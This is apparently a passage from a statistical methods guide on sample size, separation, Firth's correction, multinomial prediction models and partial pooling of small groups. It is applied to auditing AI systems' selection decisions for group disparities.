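Two other criteria, for the precision of the overall rate and of the model's apparent fit, require fewer cases in all three rows. The pmsampsize package, available in R and Stata, does these calculations for yes-or-no outcomes.

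The criteria are designed for prediction, so meeting them doesn't guarantee a precise coefficient for a small group. Riley and colleagues warn that the required sample size can rise substantially when a category of an important predictor has few events. Having many events per variable doesn't rule out this problem either. The selection regressions in *Once Upon a Team* had more than 100 rejected rows for every coefficient, but one pronoun group apparently consisted of a single developer. An auditor who wants to compare groups should plan the sample size using the reciprocals of the expected counts.

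The ratio of events to variables is still used as guidance on whether to let software choose the predictors. *Evaluating Variable Selection Methods for Multivariable Regression Models* (Ullmann, Heinze and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to test recommendations that generally advise against this with ten or fewer events per variable. The number of variables includes every predictor considered, so an auditor can't improve the ratio by dropping those with high p-values.

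### More data or Firth's correction

Separation that is due to chance quickly becomes rarer as the sample grows. Pin, Bretz and colleagues simulated a drug trial in which the dose had no effect (*Randomization-Based Inference for MCP-Mod*, 2025). They found separation in 18% of the datasets with 49 patients, 3.4% of those with 98 and none of those with 490. The smallest group in the 49-patient trial had only seven people.

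Šinkovec and colleagues compared two ways of handling separation in 72 simulated scenarios, with 1,000 datasets each. One strategy collected more cases until the separation disappeared and then used maximum likelihood, while the other applied Firth's correction to the original sample. The original samples had 80, 200 or 500 cases, of which 10% or 25% were events, and the true odds ratio ranged from 1 to 16. In some scenarios, more than a third of the datasets were separated.

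Šinkovec and colleagues compared the strategies by multiplying each one's mean squared error by its sample size. By this measure, Firth's correction was more efficient in 68 scenarios and about equal in the other four. The two strategies had similar errors in most scenarios, so the extra cases, up to 6,424 in one dataset, improved accuracy only slightly.

Stopping data collection as soon as separation disappears biases the estimate. In a study of bowel preparations, Firth's correction gave an odds ratio of 7.0 for one product in the preliminary data. The first failure with that product appeared among the patients added later. The odds ratio was 0.43 in the added patients alone and 2.7 in the combined data.

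The conclusion about efficiency also assumes that doubling the sample doubles the cost. That is reasonable for studies of patients, but collecting more decisions from a language model is usually cheap. In the scenarios where 10% of cases were events, Firth's correction detected real effects 26% of the time in the original samples and 38% in the enlarged ones. With 80 cases, about eight of them events, it detected an effect as large as an odds ratio of 16 only about 5% of the time. An auditor of a language model should therefore usually choose a large sample in advance and use Firth's correction if separation still occurs.

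### Smallest categories in multinomial models

De Jong, Eijkemans and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Size Considerations and Predictive Performance of Multinomial Logistic Prediction Models*, extended the ratio to outcomes with several categories. They divide the number of cases in the smallest category by the total number of coefficients across all the equations, excluding intercepts, which is (J − 1) × R for J categories and R predictors.

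The simulations covered 63 scenarios with three categories, 4 to 16 predictors and ratios from 3 to 50. Each model was tested on 30,000 new cases to calculate its calibration slopes, the factors by which its log-odds should be multiplied to fit those cases. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The table gives the median slopes of maximum likelihood fits with four predictors and a ratio of 10, which means 80 cases in the smallest category.

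| Shares of the three outcomes | Total cases | Calibration slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 240 | 0.82 and 0.89 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 800 | 0.91 and 0.97 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 800 | 0.91 and 0.94 |

The larger samples give better predictions, even though the smallest category is the same size in every row. At a ratio of 3 with equal categories, the slopes were only 0.56 and 0.71. Ridge and lasso penalties usually brought the slopes closer to 1, so de Jong and colleagues recommend penalties for small samples and caution with any model whose ratio is below 10. They measured how well the models predict, not whether tests of individual coefficients are reliable.

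They also applied the method to ovarian tumours. In a sample with about 36 borderline tumours, one ultrasound feature had a coefficient of −17.95 for borderline versus benign tumours, probably because no borderline tumour in the sample had that feature. Penalties shrank the coefficient to between −3 and −4. With more than three times as many patients, maximum likelihood gave −2.15.

In a sample of fixed size, adding categories makes the problem worse, because the smallest category shrinks while the number of coefficients grows. The task regressions in *Once Upon a Team* appear to have 28 predictors and 15 categories, which gives 392 coefficients, excluding intercepts. If a language model's 6,000 tasks had been spread evenly, each category would have had 400 tasks, or about one for each coefficient in the regression.

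Researchers do not even agree on how to define the ratio. Pate and colleagues calculate that a model for five types of ovarian tumour would need 4,967 patients to reach ten events per variable. They count only the 17 coefficients in one equation. Under the definition by de Jong and colleagues, which includes all 68 coefficients, the model would need about 19,870 patients. If an auditor counted only one equation's coefficients, the task regressions would have up to 14 tasks per coefficient instead of one task.

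Pate and colleagues avoid the ratio by applying their main formula to every pair of categories. Distinguishing benign tumours from advanced invasive ones requires 246 patients, but distinguishing early invasive tumours from metastatic ones requires 13,063, because these two types look alike and together make up only 8% of cases. The sample size for the whole model thus depends on how rare and how similar the categories in the hardest pair are.

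### When there are too many predictors

Separation can also come from having many predictors, even if none of them has any effect. Each additional predictor lets the dividing boundary tilt in another direction, and eventually some boundary separates the outcomes perfectly by chance. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) proves that the shift to separation is abrupt in large datasets with normally distributed predictors.

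Logistic regression almost certainly has finite estimates if the number of predictors per decision is below a threshold, and almost certainly doesn't if it is above. When 10% of the decisions are positive and no predictor has an effect, the threshold is 25.5 predictors per 100 decisions, or 1,020 predictors for 4,000 decisions. In simulations with 4,000 decisions, Candès and Sur always found finite estimates below 24 predictors per 100 decisions and never above 28. The threshold is 50 per 100 when the two outcomes are equally common, and it is lower when predictors do have effects.

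A single empty cell can make an audit with dummy variables fail far sooner. Results below the threshold can also be unreliable. Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 observations with 800 predictors in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*. The estimated coefficients averaged about 1.5 times their true size, which turns an odds ratio of 2 into 2.8. In a similar simulation, likelihood-ratio tests at the 5% level rejected 10.8% of true null hypotheses.

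Sur and Candès conclude that the rule of ten is invalid with many predictors, but their main examples have only about 2.5 events per variable, so they don't test the rule at ten. Most audits are far from this situation, with thousands of decisions and a few dozen predictors, but an audit that uses hundreds of text features or interactions could reach it.

### Merging, pooling or filling a small group

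How an auditor treats a small group in the analysis can change the finding. Suppose an AI system selected 600 of 1,000 candidates from the reference group, 5 of 20 from group C and 39 of 60 from group D. The table shows how each treatment would affect the result for group C. The last row assumes that the selection rates stay the same in a new audit.

| Treatment of group C | Odds ratio against the reference group | 95% interval |
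|---|---|---|
| Keep it separate | 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.62 |
| Merge it with group D | 0.81 | 0.52 to 1.29 |
| Partial pooling, τ = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.98 |
| Partial pooling, τ = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.48 to 1.17 |
| New audit with 500 candidates from each group | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.29 |

Merging the two groups narrows the interval, but the estimate then describes neither group and hides the disparity, because most of the merged group's members come from D, which the system slightly favours. Merging is reasonable only if the auditor has grounds to expect the system to treat both groups similarly and decides to merge them before seeing the results.

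Merging outcome categories is often easier to justify. Pate and colleagues suggest trying this first when the required sample is too large to obtain, provided the merged category is still useful. But even categories with similar names can show different effects. In *Once Upon a Team*, Claude's ratio for "she/her" developers was below 1 for software tasks but above 1 for general software tasks, so merging the two could cancel out opposite effects.

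Keeping a small group separate preserves its result, however imprecise. Readers may mistake a wide interval that includes 1 for evidence of equal treatment, so the auditor should report the counts and state which disparities the data can't rule out. A significant result can also mislead. With a standard error of 0.52, as for group C, only estimated odds ratios below 0.36 or above 2.8 are significant. If the true odds ratio were 0.7, any significant result would greatly exaggerate the disparity or reverse its direction.

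Partial pooling moves each group's coefficient towards the average for all groups. The weight on the group's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + SE²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups and SE is the standard error of the group's estimate. The table assumes the average effect is zero. With τ = 0.5, group C's estimated log odds ratio shrinks to 48% of its original value. With τ = 0.25, it shrinks to 19% and is no longer significant.

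Partial pooling protects an audit of many small groups from chance findings. But it also pulls the estimate for a group that the system really does disadvantage towards those for the other groups, especially when the group is small. With only a few groups, the data provide little information about the between-group spread τ, so the auditor should report results for more than one value of τ, alongside the unpooled estimate.

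When the auditor invents the applicants, the best option is to add members to the small group, since a rare group can be made as large as a common one with little extra effort. The added applicants must be new ones, not repeated runs on the same 20. Equal group sizes don't distort the comparison between groups, but the auditor has to reweight the results to estimate the overall selection rate in a real pool.

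Outcome categories are harder to fill because the system's decisions determine how many cases fall into each one. A pilot with a few hundred cases can show which categories are rare, and the auditor can then write more cases that are likely to fall into them. The auditor can also use the pilot's rates to simulate the planned analysis and see how wide the intervals will be and how often separation will occur. Šinkovec and colleagues recommend such simulation at the design stage. In an audit of past decisions, the auditor can get more cases only by collecting decisions over a longer period or submitting test cases to the same system.
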